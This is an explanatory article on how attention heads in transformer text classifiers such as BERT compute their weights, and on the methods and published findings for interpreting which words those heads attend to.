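# What attention heads in text classifiers attend to, and what that shows about the features they have learned

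## How does an attention head in a text classifier work?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. Many classifiers are now transformers, a type of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues proposed for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). In a transformer, units called attention heads pass information between words. For each word, a head computes a weight between 0 and 1 for every word it can draw on, then takes a weighted average of information from those words.

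Anyone with access to the model can print these weights, which accounts for much of the interest in them. If a head in a sentiment classifier gives most of its weight to "dull" and "tedious", a reader might conclude that the head has learned to detect unfavourable adjectives. Researchers say that a head "attends to" a word when it gives the word a large weight. The phrase is a metaphor and can mislead, because nothing in the arithmetic corresponds to noticing a word or caring about it. A four-word review, "the film is dull", is enough to show what the arithmetic does.

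### From words to vectors

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary has 30,000 entries in BERT, the Google model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *BERT* and that many later classifiers start from. BERT also adds special tokens that are not part of the text, with [CLS] at the start and [SEP] at the end. The review thus becomes six tokens: [CLS], the, film, is, dull, [SEP]. The model gathers the information it needs to classify the whole text at the position of the [CLS] token.

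The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, this vector has 768 numbers and is the sum of one vector for the token itself, one for its position and one that marks whether it belongs to the first or second text of a pair. The position vector is necessary because attention alone ignores word order and would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" alike. Modern large language models typically add position later, by applying it to the queries and keys inside each head (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

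### Queries, keys and weights

Every head has its own learned matrices. Multiplying a token's vector by three of them produces three shorter vectors, the token's query, key and value, which in BERT-base have 64 numbers each. To find out how much weight token A gives to token B, the head takes the dot product of A's query and B's key: it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The sum is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. The head divides it by the square root of d, the length of the key. A function called softmax then turns A's scores into weights, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Finally the head averages the value vectors in those proportions. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

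softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The division by √d affects how sharp the weights are. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. For d = 64, a typical score is then around 8 in size, and two scores 8 apart give weights in a ratio of about 3,000 to 1. The head would put nearly all its weight on one token, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that training stalls when this happens because the gradients become tiny. Dividing by √d reduces the gap from 8 to 1 and the ratio to about 2.7 to 1.

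Suppose one head, using the query from [CLS], produces the following scaled scores for the review. The numbers are invented, but a real model would apply the softmax in the same way.

| Token | Scaled score | e to that power | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| the | 0 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| film | 1 | 2.7 | 0.08 |
| is | 0 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| dull | 2 | 7.4 | 0.22 |
| [SEP] | 3 | 20.1 | 0.61 |

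Only the differences between scores affect the weights, so adding 5 to all six scores would leave the weights unchanged. The weights always add up to 1. Among the real words, "dull" gets the most weight, nearly three times as much as "film", as one would hope in a sentiment classifier. Yet most of the weight goes to [SEP], a marker with no sentiment of its own. The scores in this example are made up, but *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) reports a similar pattern in a trained model, with over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 going to [SEP]. It is not obvious from the formula why a trained model should put so much weight there.

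### Rows and columns

The six weights in the table are one row of the head's attention map. The head also computes a row for each of the other five tokens, so the full map for this review is a six-by-six table. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 maps with a total of 5,184 weights for a four-word review.

A row gives the weights used in one token's average, which sum to 1. A column gives the weight that each token in the text places on one particular token. Its sum isn't fixed, and in this map it could be anywhere from nearly 0 to nearly 6. The average of the column, leaving out the token's weight on itself, is the token's received attention. "Dull" might have high received attention because "film" and "is" both give it a lot of weight, even though [CLS] gives it hardly any. Saying that a head "attends to dull" could therefore refer to the column or to a single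 row, and the difference can be important for classification.

### What a head passes on

The attention map covers only half of what a head does. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes two separate pairs of matrices in a head. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The second pair is the value matrix and an output matrix, which converts the head's 64 numbers back into a full-length vector. This pair forms the OV circuit, which determines what the head passes on from wherever it attends.

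Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify separating how a head chooses its attention weights from what information it moves. Suppose we run a model once, record every head's attention weights, and run it again with those weights fixed. If the model has only attention layers, and we ignore some rescaling steps, the output scores on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. All the non-linear behaviour therefore comes from choosing the weights, and moving information with them takes only multiplication and addition. Real classifiers have other non-linear parts, so fixing the weights does not make the whole model linear, but the two steps within each head are separate in the same way.

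Suppose the invented head's OV circuit turns "dull" into 5 units along a direction that the classifier later counts towards "negative". The head then contributes 0.22 × 5, or 1.1 units, to the [CLS] vector from that word. Other heads could have exactly the same attention map but different effects, so the map alone can't distinguish them. A second head whose OV circuit turns "dull" into half a unit would contribute 0.11, and a third might contribute a negative amount and push the classification the other way.

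The OV half is much harder to read. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) notes that one can plot an attention pattern and read it directly, whereas a value vector is a dense list of numbers, with no reason for any single one to match something a person could name. This difference has probably tilted research towards the half that is easier to plot.

### From many heads to one category

The heads in a layer run in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues describe joining the heads' outputs end to end (in BERT-base, twelve outputs of 64 numbers make 768 again) and multiplying the result by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as multiplying each head's output by its own slice of that matrix and adding up the results. The second description is more useful here because it shows what a single head contributes. The model adds this sum to the token's existing vector, so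 each token carries a running total of every layer's contributions, called the residual stream. A small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately, and the next layer repeats the process with new queries, keys and values.

Stacking layers makes the attention maps harder to read. In the first layer, the column labeled "dull" refers to the embedding of "dull" plus its position. From the second layer on, the column keeps that label, but the vector at that position already contains information from "film", "is" and the special tokens, and it continues to change with each layer.

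After the last layer, BERT keeps only the final [CLS] vector. The output layer has one row of 768 learned numbers per category, and the dot product of that row with the [CLS] vector is the category's score. A final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For example, if "negative" scores 2.1 and "positive" scores −0.4, the probabilities are 0.92 and 0.08. With two categories, the output layer adds 1,536 numbers to BERT's 110 million. Fine-tuning, the further training on labelled examples that turns BERT into a classifier, adjusts all of them, including those in the query and key matrices. Devlin and colleagues warn that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning.

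*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) describes a variant, MaxPoolBERT, that takes the largest value at each vector position across all tokens and layers, instead of using only the [CLS] vector. It classifies more accurately, especially where training data are scarce, so the other tokens' vectors evidently hold useful information that [CLS] misses.

### Three kinds of classifier

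People also study attention in designs other than fine-tuned encoders such as BERT, and which rows of the attention matrix are worth reading depends on the design.

Before transformers, the usual choice was a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word and keeps a running summary. Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding*, put a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network that runs in both directions. Each attention unit uses a learned vector, the same for every text, instead of a query from each token, so it produces one row of weights over the words rather than a square table. The output layer receives all the weighted averages, so every row affects the prediction. In predicting the star ratings of Yelp reviews, this model reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for a recurrent network that took the maximum over the words.

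Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) analysed an even simpler model in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*. It has one softmax attention layer with a [CLS] query and a linear output for two categories. They trained the embeddings for a single step, trained the [CLS] vector until it converged, and proved that the softmax then selects the tokens that predict the category. In this model, the attention map therefore shows what people hope it shows. But the model has no separate key and value matrices, so the same embedding determines both a token's weight and its effect on the answer. This ties the two together far more closely than in BERT.

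In a fine-tuned encoder, the output layer uses only the final [CLS] vector, so in the last layer only the [CLS] row of each map can affect the answer. For the six-token review, that is 12 of the 72 rows. In earlier layers, every row may affect the answer, because it changes vectors that [CLS] uses later. This design is still in use. *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026) describes a classifier made by fine-tuning ModernBERT-large, a newer relative of BERT, to choose among five sentiment categories from the [CLS] vector.

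A large language model doesn't need an output layer for categories. It predicts the next token, and the prompt is written so that this token should be a category word like "negative". Each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the row for "film" has no weight on "dull", and about half of the map is empty. Column averages therefore need careful interpretation, because every row can give weight to the first token but only the final row can give weight to the last. The model predicts its answer from the final token, so that token's row plays the role of the [CLS] row.

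Earlier rows matter too. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied three models of three to four billion parameters. Each line of their prompts gives an example sentence, an arrow and an arbitrary label such as "foo" or "bar", except the last, which has a new sentence and an arrow but no label. At that last arrow, about ninety heads in the upper layers of Qwen3-4B attend to the labels of examples from the same category as the new sentence, and copy them. This works only because some twenty heads in the middle layers have already attended from each label back to its sentence and added the sentence's category to the label's vector. Someone who inspected only the final row would see weight on "foo" and might conclude that the words of the examples played no part.

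Cost keeps both encoders and language models in use. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned BERT-type encoders with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On news topics, the best encoder had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 94.6, and the best language model had 91.4. On long film reviews, the best language model scored 96.5 and the best encoder 94.8. A million classifications cost $5 to $33 with the encoders and $192 to $2,702 with the language models. Newer language models have since overtaken GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the accuracy figures may have changed.

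### What one would like to know about a head

Claims about what a head has "learned" are usually claims about features. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations (the intermediate vectors it computes). For example, Gao and Gao's middle-layer heads add a single direction per task to a label's vector, and that direction separates the two categories. Researchers test whether a component matters through ablation, which means switching it off, or replacing its output with an average, and seeing what changes.

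For any head in a classifier, we can ask which words it tracks, which category or categories it contributes to, and whether what it tracks carries over to another task or model. An attention map bears directly on only the first question. Because the map contains no category scores, answering the second requires comparing categories or intervening in the model. Answering the third requires a second task or model.

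## How do researchers find out which words a head attends to?

BERT-base has 144 heads, so running it on 1,000 reviews produces 144,000 attention maps. With that many maps, researchers could find a striking example to support almost any hypothesis. They therefore reduce the maps to a form they can compare, most simply a ranked list of words for each head.

### From maps to a ranked list

Researchers first choose texts at random within each category. In *Classifying Scientific Publications with BERT*, Garcia-Silva and Gomez-Perez (2021) fine-tuned BERT and two related models to sort papers into 22 research fields, then examined attention on up to 500 papers per field.

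Researchers next choose which rows of the map to count. *Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization* (2021) uses only the [CLS] row, which feeds into the answer. Garcia-Silva and Gomez-Perez instead averaged whole columns in the last layer, so their figures include rows with no effect on the category. They also averaged the 12 heads, which hides any differences between the heads.

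Researchers then have to combine the weights for word pieces into weights for whole words. *What Does BERT Look At?* sums the weights going to a word's pieces and averages the weights coming from them, which keeps every row adding up to 1. About 8% of the words in its newspaper text needed this. Garcia-Silva and Gomez-Perez averaged in both directions. A word whose three pieces each receive a weight of 0.04 scores 0.12 under the first rule and 0.04 under the second. Summing favours words with many pieces, which tend to be rare or technical.

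Special tokens usually get so much weight that they obscure the real words, so most rankings leave them out. Some researchers also rescale the remaining weights so that they sum to 1. In the invented map for "the film is dull", removing [CLS] and [SEP] and rescaling raises the weight on "dull" from 0.22 to 0.61. Rescaling is risky for a head that puts 99% of its weight on [SEP], because the last 1% can then look like the head's speciality. Researchers can make this problem visible by reporting how much weight the ranking discards.

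Finally, the researcher averages the attention each word receives over the texts that contain it, and sorts the words by that average. The average weight is 0.05 in a text of 20 tokens but 0.005 in a text of 200, so before averaging, the researcher multiplies each weight by the number of tokens in its text. This puts texts of different lengths on the same scale, where 1 means an equal share of the attention.

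The lists of most attended words are often easy to interpret, but a word can rank high without distinguishing the categories. For computer science papers, the list that Garcia-Silva and Gomez-Perez obtained from BERT includes "data", "image" and "network", and for history and archaeology it includes "historical" and "archaeological". Commas and stop words such as "the" and "of" also appear throughout the lists. The lists rank words by how often they received above-average attention, which favors common words. Even without stop words, BERT's most attended words had a 60% overlap with the words that occur in the most papers, but only a 43% overlap with the words chosen by chi-square, a statistic for how strongly a word depends on the category. Simple classifiers trained on the attended words were also generally less accurate than those trained on the chi-square words.

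### Comparing categories

A simple remedy is to divide the attention a word receives in texts of one category by the attention it receives in all texts. A ratio of 1 means that the category makes no difference. The table applies this to invented numbers for one head and 1,000 film reviews, half of them negative, each 50 tokens long. If the head spread its attention equally, every token would receive a weight of 0.02.

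| Word | Negative reviews with the word | Positive reviews with the word | Received attention, negative | Received attention, positive | Received attention, all | Ratio for "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 300 | 300 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| dull | 60 | 20 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.050 | 1.2 |
| avoid | 40 | 40 | 0.080 | 0.010 | 0.045 | 1.8 |
| plodding | 1 | 2 | 0.120 | 0.015 | 0.050 | 2.4 |

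"Plodding" ranks first, but its score depends on a single negative review. The vocabulary has thousands of rare words, so a few will always have extreme ratios by chance. Researchers can remove most of them by requiring each word to appear a minimum number of times, or by checking whether it keeps its rank in a second batch of texts.

"Avoid" occurs often enough, but this head might be attending to whatever word comes last rather than to warnings. Negative reviews may end with "Avoid.", while positive ones use the word mid-sentence ("I usually avoid musicals"). Researchers can test this by moving the word, or by measuring how much attention other words receive in the same position.

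*What Does BERT Look At?* similarly tests how well heads track grammatical relations by comparing each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. One head links direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the best such rule, so position explains less than half of its success. Another head links nouns to the nouns they modify with 70.4% accuracy, almost the same as the best rule's 70.2%.

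The ratio also understates the difference for "dull", which receives three times as much attention in negative reviews as in positive ones. Three quarters of the reviews containing "dull" are negative, so the average over all reviews is mostly an average over negative ones. A word found only in negative reviews would get a ratio of exactly 1, however much attention it received. Counting reviews without the word as zeros raises the ratio for "dull" to 1.8, but the ratio would then be 1.5 even for a head that gave every word equal weight, because the word is more common in negative reviews. It is safer to compare the two categories directly and report word frequencies separately.

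Researchers can get larger counts by pooling words into groups. In *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis*, Wu, Nguyen and Ong (2020) compared attention with a lexicon of words that people had rated for emotional content. They trained small transformers on film reviews and spoken life stories, then traced the attention weights back from the last layer to the input words. In both tasks, the words that accumulated the most attention were rich in emotional meaning. The tracing ignores the feed-forward networks and the residual stream, so it follows the attention weights rather than the flow of information through the model.

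### A statistical test for a head's role

Even a large average can come from a few odd texts. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, dealt with this by turning the question into a hypothesis test. For each role a head might have, they define a "sieve", the set of tokens that a head with this role should attend to. The sieve for a "local" head contains the tokens within two places of the current one. For a "delimiter" head it contains [CLS] and [SEP], for a "syntactic" head the grammatically related words, and for a "block" head the tokens of the same sentence. The score is then

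sieve bias = (average weight on tokens in the sieve) / (average weight on all tokens)

If a head puts 0.4 of its attention on two delimiters in a 20-token text, the average for the sieve is 0.2, the average for all tokens is 0.05, and the score is 0.2 / 0.05 = 4. A head with random, untrained weights would score about 1.

Pande and colleagues computed this score on 1,000 texts for every head and role, in BERT models fine-tuned for four tasks, one of them sentiment analysis. The null hypothesis is that the head's true mean score is 3 or less. They assign the role only if a one-tailed test rejects this at the 5% level. Suppose a head has a mean score of 3.4. With a standard deviation of 4 across texts, the standard error is 0.13 and the head passes easily. With a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is 0.32, the p-value is about 0.10, and the head fails. (These figures are invented,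 but the paper shows a real head whose average is above 3 and which fails the test.)

The threshold of 3 is partly subjective. Pande and colleagues chose it because it was the first whole number above the mean of all their scores, about 2.8. With this threshold, only 1.8% of p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95, so few cases were doubtful.

The researchers test each role separately, so a head can have several, and many do. On average, 73% of heads counted as delimiter heads, and only 9% had no role. The researchers also split the four roles into nine finer ones, and one head in the model for matching questions with answers had eight of them. Depending on the task, between 42% and 89% of syntactic heads were also local heads. Grammatically related words are often neighbours, so, as with "avoid", the same weights fit both a grammatical description and a positional one.

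They also compared the scores before and after fine-tuning. Scores in the first eight layers hardly changed. In the last four, attention to [SEP] fell and attention within the same sentence rose, so those layers are probably the best place to look for heads shaped by classification training. None of the four roles concerns the meaning of words, but one could define a sieve of unfavourable adjectives and run the same test.

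*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) uses a more recent score with a similar form. It divides the attention on target positions by the share they would get if attention were spread evenly, and assigns a head to its highest-scoring class if the ratio is at least 30. This threshold is stricter for shorter texts. With one target position, a ratio of 30 requires 61% of the head's attention in a text of 50 tokens, but only 3% in a text of 1,000.

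### Starting from the head's effect

All these methods start with attention and don't show whether it affects the output. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) start with the effect on the output instead. They studied a small language model with two layers of eight heads and no feed-forward networks. For each head, they replaced its output with its average and ran the model on 100,000 text samples. They then took the 1,000 tokens whose prediction worsened most and looked at where the head had been attending just before each one.

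A program sorts these cases into patterns by looking at the most attended token, the current token and the next one. It checks for repeated sequences first, then for brackets and similar pairs, then for set phrases with a gap ("prevent … from"), and then for ordinary short phrases. The head is labelled with the pattern that explains the most cases. For one second-layer head, 98% of cases involved closing a bracket, a quotation mark or a similar pair. A first-layer head got the same label with only 23%, and its attention was spread more widely. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a label can rest on a minority of cases, and they read through the unexplained ones by hand.

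The same procedure would also work for a classifier. A researcher would switch off a head, collect the texts whose correct category loses the most probability, and look at what [CLS] attends to in those texts. This finds the texts where the head matters, even if it attends to [SEP] the rest of the time. But 1,000 tokens from 100,000 samples are an extreme selection, and they show little about how the head usually behaves.

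### Sorting maps by shape

Both the sieves and the list of patterns require someone to think of candidates in advance. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid this by treating attention maps as images. They took 256-by-256-token maps from three code-generating models, hid half of each map, and trained an image model to fill in the missing parts. They had to use the logarithms of the attention weights, because a few tokens that received very high attention otherwise spoiled the reconstruction.

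The trained image model turns each map into a list of 512 numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. Katzy and colleagues then clustered each head's maps separately, using about 110,000 maps per head. Some clusters show familiar patterns, such as diagonal lines (attention at a constant distance) or vertical stripes (many tokens attending to the same one). Others contain nested squares that the researchers had not seen described before.

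They also fed the models random tokens. The squares disappeared, but one pattern still resembled the diagonals seen with real code. This is a useful control for any study of attention, because a pattern that also appears with random input can't depend on what the text means.

The clusters alone don't show which words a head attends to, because a stripe looks the same whether its column belongs to "dull" or to a comma. But the number of clusters suggests how many different things a head does, and researchers can then rank the words within each cluster. Katzy and colleagues worked only with Java code of a fixed length, so it is not yet known how well the method sorts maps from ordinary prose.

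### Investigating a single head with HeadVis

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic demonstrate an interactive tool on the language model Claude Haiku 3.5. Their first example is a kind of induction head.

An induction head continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, write the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the head attends from the second "cat" to "sat", the token that followed the first "cat", and makes "sat" more likely as the next token. This takes two heads. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it, so the vector at "sat" records that "cat" came before. The induction head then attends to a token whose vector records that "cat" preceded it.

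Olsson and colleagues identify such heads with repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists six among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. In larger models, the match between the two A's can be loose. The heads that Gao and Gao found copying labels from examples of the same category seem to follow this looser version of the rule.

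A HeadVis user starts with a scatter plot of all the heads, arranged by metrics the user chooses. One metric is the induction score, the average weight a head gives to the tokens that literal induction picks out. The user then selects a head and browses real texts, grouped by the largest attention weight in each. For one head, Luger and colleagues noticed a poem in which the word "gleam" attended strongly to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not occurred earlier in the poem, so literal induction could not explain this attention.

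The next step is attribution, which splits the head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. It relies on a separately trained model that breaks activations into ten million features. At "gleam", the strongest pair was a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit copied the line break to the output. So the head copies what followed an earlier match, as a literal induction head does, but it matches rhymes instead of identical tokens. A ranking of attended words would have put the line break at the top and would not have shown the rhyme.

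Attribution explains one pair of tokens at a time, so users still need to check whether the explanation holds elsewhere. HeadVis lets them type their own sentences and immediately see the head's attention, although the public version lacks this function. Luger and colleagues used this function on a head that attends between place names, whose rule they could not work out from real texts. To test the rhyme head, one could write couplets with new rhymes, then change the last word so that the lines no longer rhyme.

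### Strongest examples and random samples

The texts on which a head attends most strongly can give a false picture of what it does, though they are a natural place to start. A head might give "dull" a weight of 0.9 in 20 texts out of 10,000, and otherwise give about half its weight to commas. The 20 strongest examples would all contain "dull", and the head would seem to detect boring films. In HeadVis, the strongest examples for one head included no multiple-choice questions, although earlier work had identified that head by its role in answering them.

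A random sample shows what the head usually does, and how often, but it can miss rare behavior. A sample of 100 texts has a 95% chance of including at least one instance of something that happens in 3% of texts, but even a sample of 200 would most likely include none of the 20 texts with "dull". Researchers therefore need both kinds of example, and preferably some from the range in between.

Random texts also let researchers run a stricter test, in which they predict the head's maps on texts that weren't used to form the hypothesis. Hayes, Li and Andreas automated this in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026). They recorded maps on randomly selected short stories and gave a summary of each head's largest weights to Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote a Python program to reproduce the maps from the text alone. They then scored the programs on other stories. For every pair of tokens,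 they compared the real weight with the predicted one, then divided the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones, so a perfect prediction scores 100%.

With the best available program for each head, the average was 69% for GPT-2 and 79% for a three-billion-parameter Llama model. BERT's heads were harder to predict. For nearly 96% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was one Claude had written for a different head, so an explanation that fits the examples it came from may not be the best one for new texts.

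High scores can also be easy to get, because many of GPT-2's heads attend mainly to the first token of the text, and a program that does the same will match them well. Hayes and colleagues therefore replaced the models' real attention maps with the programs' maps, starting with the best matches. Maps from the wrong type of program ruined the models' predictions by the time 5 to 10% of heads had been replaced, while maps from the right programs did far less damage. But in TinyLlama, another of the models, switching off the best-matched heads did no more harm than replacing them until about a quarter of all heads had been switched off. The model hardly needed those heads, even though the programs had predicted where they attended.

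## What have heads in text classifiers been found to attend to?

What heads attend to depends a good deal on the classifier's design. In small classifiers with a single attention layer, much of the weight goes to words a person would also pick out, such as "worst" in a restaurant review. In BERT and similar models, special tokens, punctuation and nearby words get most of the weight, and heads that track a topic or a sentiment are harder to find. Most of the detailed evidence dates from 2017 to 2021 and concerns models that are old and small by today's standards, so the few results from 2025 and 2026 are a useful check on it.

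### Small classifiers with several attention units

In 2017, Lin and colleagues gave their recurrent classifier 30 attention units, hoping that each would pick out a different aspect of the text. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because all 30 units may settle on the same few useful words. The researchers therefore added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

P = ‖AAᵀ − I‖²

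Here A is the table of weights, with one row per unit and one column per word. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squares of all entries. Each off-diagonal entry of AAᵀ is the dot product of two units' rows, which is large when both units give high weight to the same words. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of a row with itself, which reaches 1 only if the unit puts all its weight on one word.

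Suppose two units attend to a text of four words. If both units split their weight equally between the first two words, the penalty is 1. If one unit splits its weight equally between the first two words and the other between the last two, the penalty is 0.5. It falls to 0 only when each unit puts all its weight on a single word and the two words differ. The penalty therefore makes the units sharper as well as more varied, so a sharp row in this model is partly due to it.

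Lin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the age group of a tweet's author, with and without the penalty, and plotted the attention weights of six of its 30 units for one randomly chosen tweet. Without the penalty, the six units had similar weights, and the total over all 30 was concentrated on "it", which has little to do with age. With the penalty, the units' weights differed, and the total shifted to "mail-replies spam". The penalty also raised accuracy from 79.3% to 80.5% on this task and from 61.7% to 64.2% on predicting Yelp star ratings. One tweet is weak evidence of what the units usually attend to, but the gains in accuracy suggest that the more varied weights were more useful.

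Their Yelp heat maps show the sum of all 30 rows, so they describe the classifier as a whole rather than any single row. In most short reviews, the weight covered all the phrases that signalled an extreme rating. In one longer, favourable review, much of the weight went to "so much fun" and little to "amazing food". The researchers drew these examples from one-star and five-star reviews that the classifier labelled with more than 80% confidence. Such reviews probably contain more obvious sentiment words than most.

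Mehta, Rangwala and Ramakrishnan (2019), in *Compact Multi-Head Self-Attention for Learning Supervised Text Representations*, built a similar classifier with fewer parameters. Each head scores a word by comparing its vector u with a context vector c, which starts out as the average of the text's word embeddings. A full comparison, cᵀWu, needs a separate matrix W for each head, which in this model would have 10,000 numbers. Mehta and colleagues replaced W with the product of two vectors, p and q, so each head needs only 200 numbers. The score is then (p·c)(q·u), before some rescaling.

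The attention weights of six words in Yelp reviews varied with the star rating. "Amazing", "happy" and "recommended" tended to get more weight in reviews with higher ratings, while "poor", "terrible" and "worst" got less. But "amazing" also got a high weight in two-star reviews, where it often came after "not", as in "was ok but not amazing", and the classifier gave "not" and "amazing" similar weights. The same word can have a different weight in a different phrase because the recurrent network has already mixed information from neighbouring words into its vector.

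Mehta and colleagues also listed the most attended words for several categories. For one-star reviews, the list includes "inconsiderate", "rudest" and "worst", but also "friendly", "pizza" and "some". For news stories about shipping, it includes "tanker" and "cargo". For stories about money markets, it includes "currencies" and "monetary", along with "miyazawa" and "stoltenberg", the names of two finance ministers at the time. The stories date from 1987, so the ministers' names would be of little use for classifying later news. Because the lists are by category, not by head, they don't show whether one head attended to shipping words and another to money words.

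The two studies disagree on whether it helps to force heads to differ. When Mehta and colleagues tried a penalty adapted from the 2017 penalty, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 94.8% on the news stories and from 90.0% to 87.4% on film reviews. They found, however, that several heads were better than one, and that 15 heads gave the best results on both long Yelp reviews and film reviews.

### Pre-trained BERT

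Some of BERT's heads have a clear pattern of attention even before fine-tuning. The 2019 study *What Does BERT Look At?* recorded BERT's attention on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one. Most of these heads are in the earlier layers. Heads in early layers often attend to [CLS], those in middle layers to [SEP], and those in late layers to full stops and commas.

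Some first-layer heads spread their attention so widely that no word gets more than about 10%, and their output is roughly an average of the whole passage. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) also described first-layer heads that summarise the surrounding text. In BERT's last layer, attention from [CLS] is broad too. Its average entropy, a measure of spread, is 3.89 nats, the same as if attention were divided equally among 49 tokens. A fine-tuned classifier makes its prediction from [CLS], so at the start of fine-tuning that prediction draws on attention spread very widely over the text.

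The table shows that heads in the 2019 study beat the best fixed-distance rule on direct objects and at least one other grammatical relation.

| Relation | Best head, accuracy | Best fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Article to its noun ("the" → "film") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Passive auxiliary to its verb ("was" → "cut") | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Possessive to its noun ("its" → "plot") | 80.5% | 47.7% |
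| Preposition to its object ("in" → "Paris") | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject to its verb ("critics" → "agree") | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Particle to its verb ("up" → "give") | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The highest score, for particles, is among the least impressive because the rule already gets 91.4%. No head does well on grammar as a whole, but several do well on one or two relations. BERT had no grammatical labels in training, so these heads are a by-product of learning to fill in missing words and to judge whether one passage follows another.

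One head in layer 5 links a mention of a person or thing to an earlier mention of the same one. It picks a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for a rule that picks the nearest earlier mention with the same main word and 69% for a more elaborate set of rules. The head sometimes matches synonyms as well as repeated words, which may explain part of its advantage over the simpler rule.

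It is less clear whether a language model depends on its grammatical heads. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) reports mixed to negative evidence. When these heads were forced to attend to the wrong noun, the model's predictions still fitted the true subject better.

### Fine-tuned encoders

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, fine-tuned BERT for seven tasks, including the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, and sorted the resulting attention maps into five types. Vertical maps have stripes at one or two tokens, diagonal maps show attention to the previous or next token, and a mixed type combines the two. In block maps, which occur only in tasks with two sentences, tokens attend within their own sentence. The remaining maps, called heterogeneous, vary with the input and have no simple shape.

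Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 maps by hand, trained an image classifier on them, and used it to sort maps from up to 1,000 texts per task. Heterogeneous maps, which have no simple shape, made up between 32% (for recognising paraphrases) and 61% (for recognising duplicate questions). They treat these figures as upper limits on the share of heads that could track something linguistic beyond neighbours and markers, because a map without a simple shape need not track anything meaningful.

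The researchers tested whether the vertical stripes came from meaningful words by measuring attention to nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negations. They found that the stripes came almost entirely from [CLS] and [SEP]. Fine-tuning raised some heads' attention to nouns and direct objects in three tasks, and to negations in the task of matching questions with answers, but these weights were still negligible compared with those of the special tokens. The [CLS] rows in the last layer, which feed directly into the answer, gave most weight to [SEP] in four tasks, including sentiment, and to punctuation in the other three.

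These results don't rule out a head that tracks words like "dull", because the researchers didn't measure sentiment words as a group. They did find two heads that seemed well suited to the models' tasks. In the models for rating sentence similarity and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, a head in layer 2 and another in layer 4 gave high weights to words that occurred in both sentences. Two other heads, in pre-trained BERT, linked words describing an event to the event's participants, such as "agitated" to "he" in "He was becoming agitated". Switching off either one didn't reduce the fine-tuned models' accuracy.

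Kovaleva and colleagues also compared each head's attention maps before and after fine-tuning. In every task except detecting duplicate questions, the last two layers changed most. On film reviews, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 49%, about chance, to 92%. Most of what a fine-tuned classifier's heads attend to therefore comes from pre-training, even though the classifier's answers depend heavily on fine-tuning.

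Attention to field-specific words is easier to see in the classifiers of scientific papers that Garcia-Silva and Gomez-Perez studied in 2021. In BERT's last layer, 8,840 words (16% of the vocabulary) received above-average attention, not counting special tokens. The count was 12,265 (22%) for SciBERT and 17,773 (32%) for BioBERT, two versions of BERT pre-trained on scientific text.

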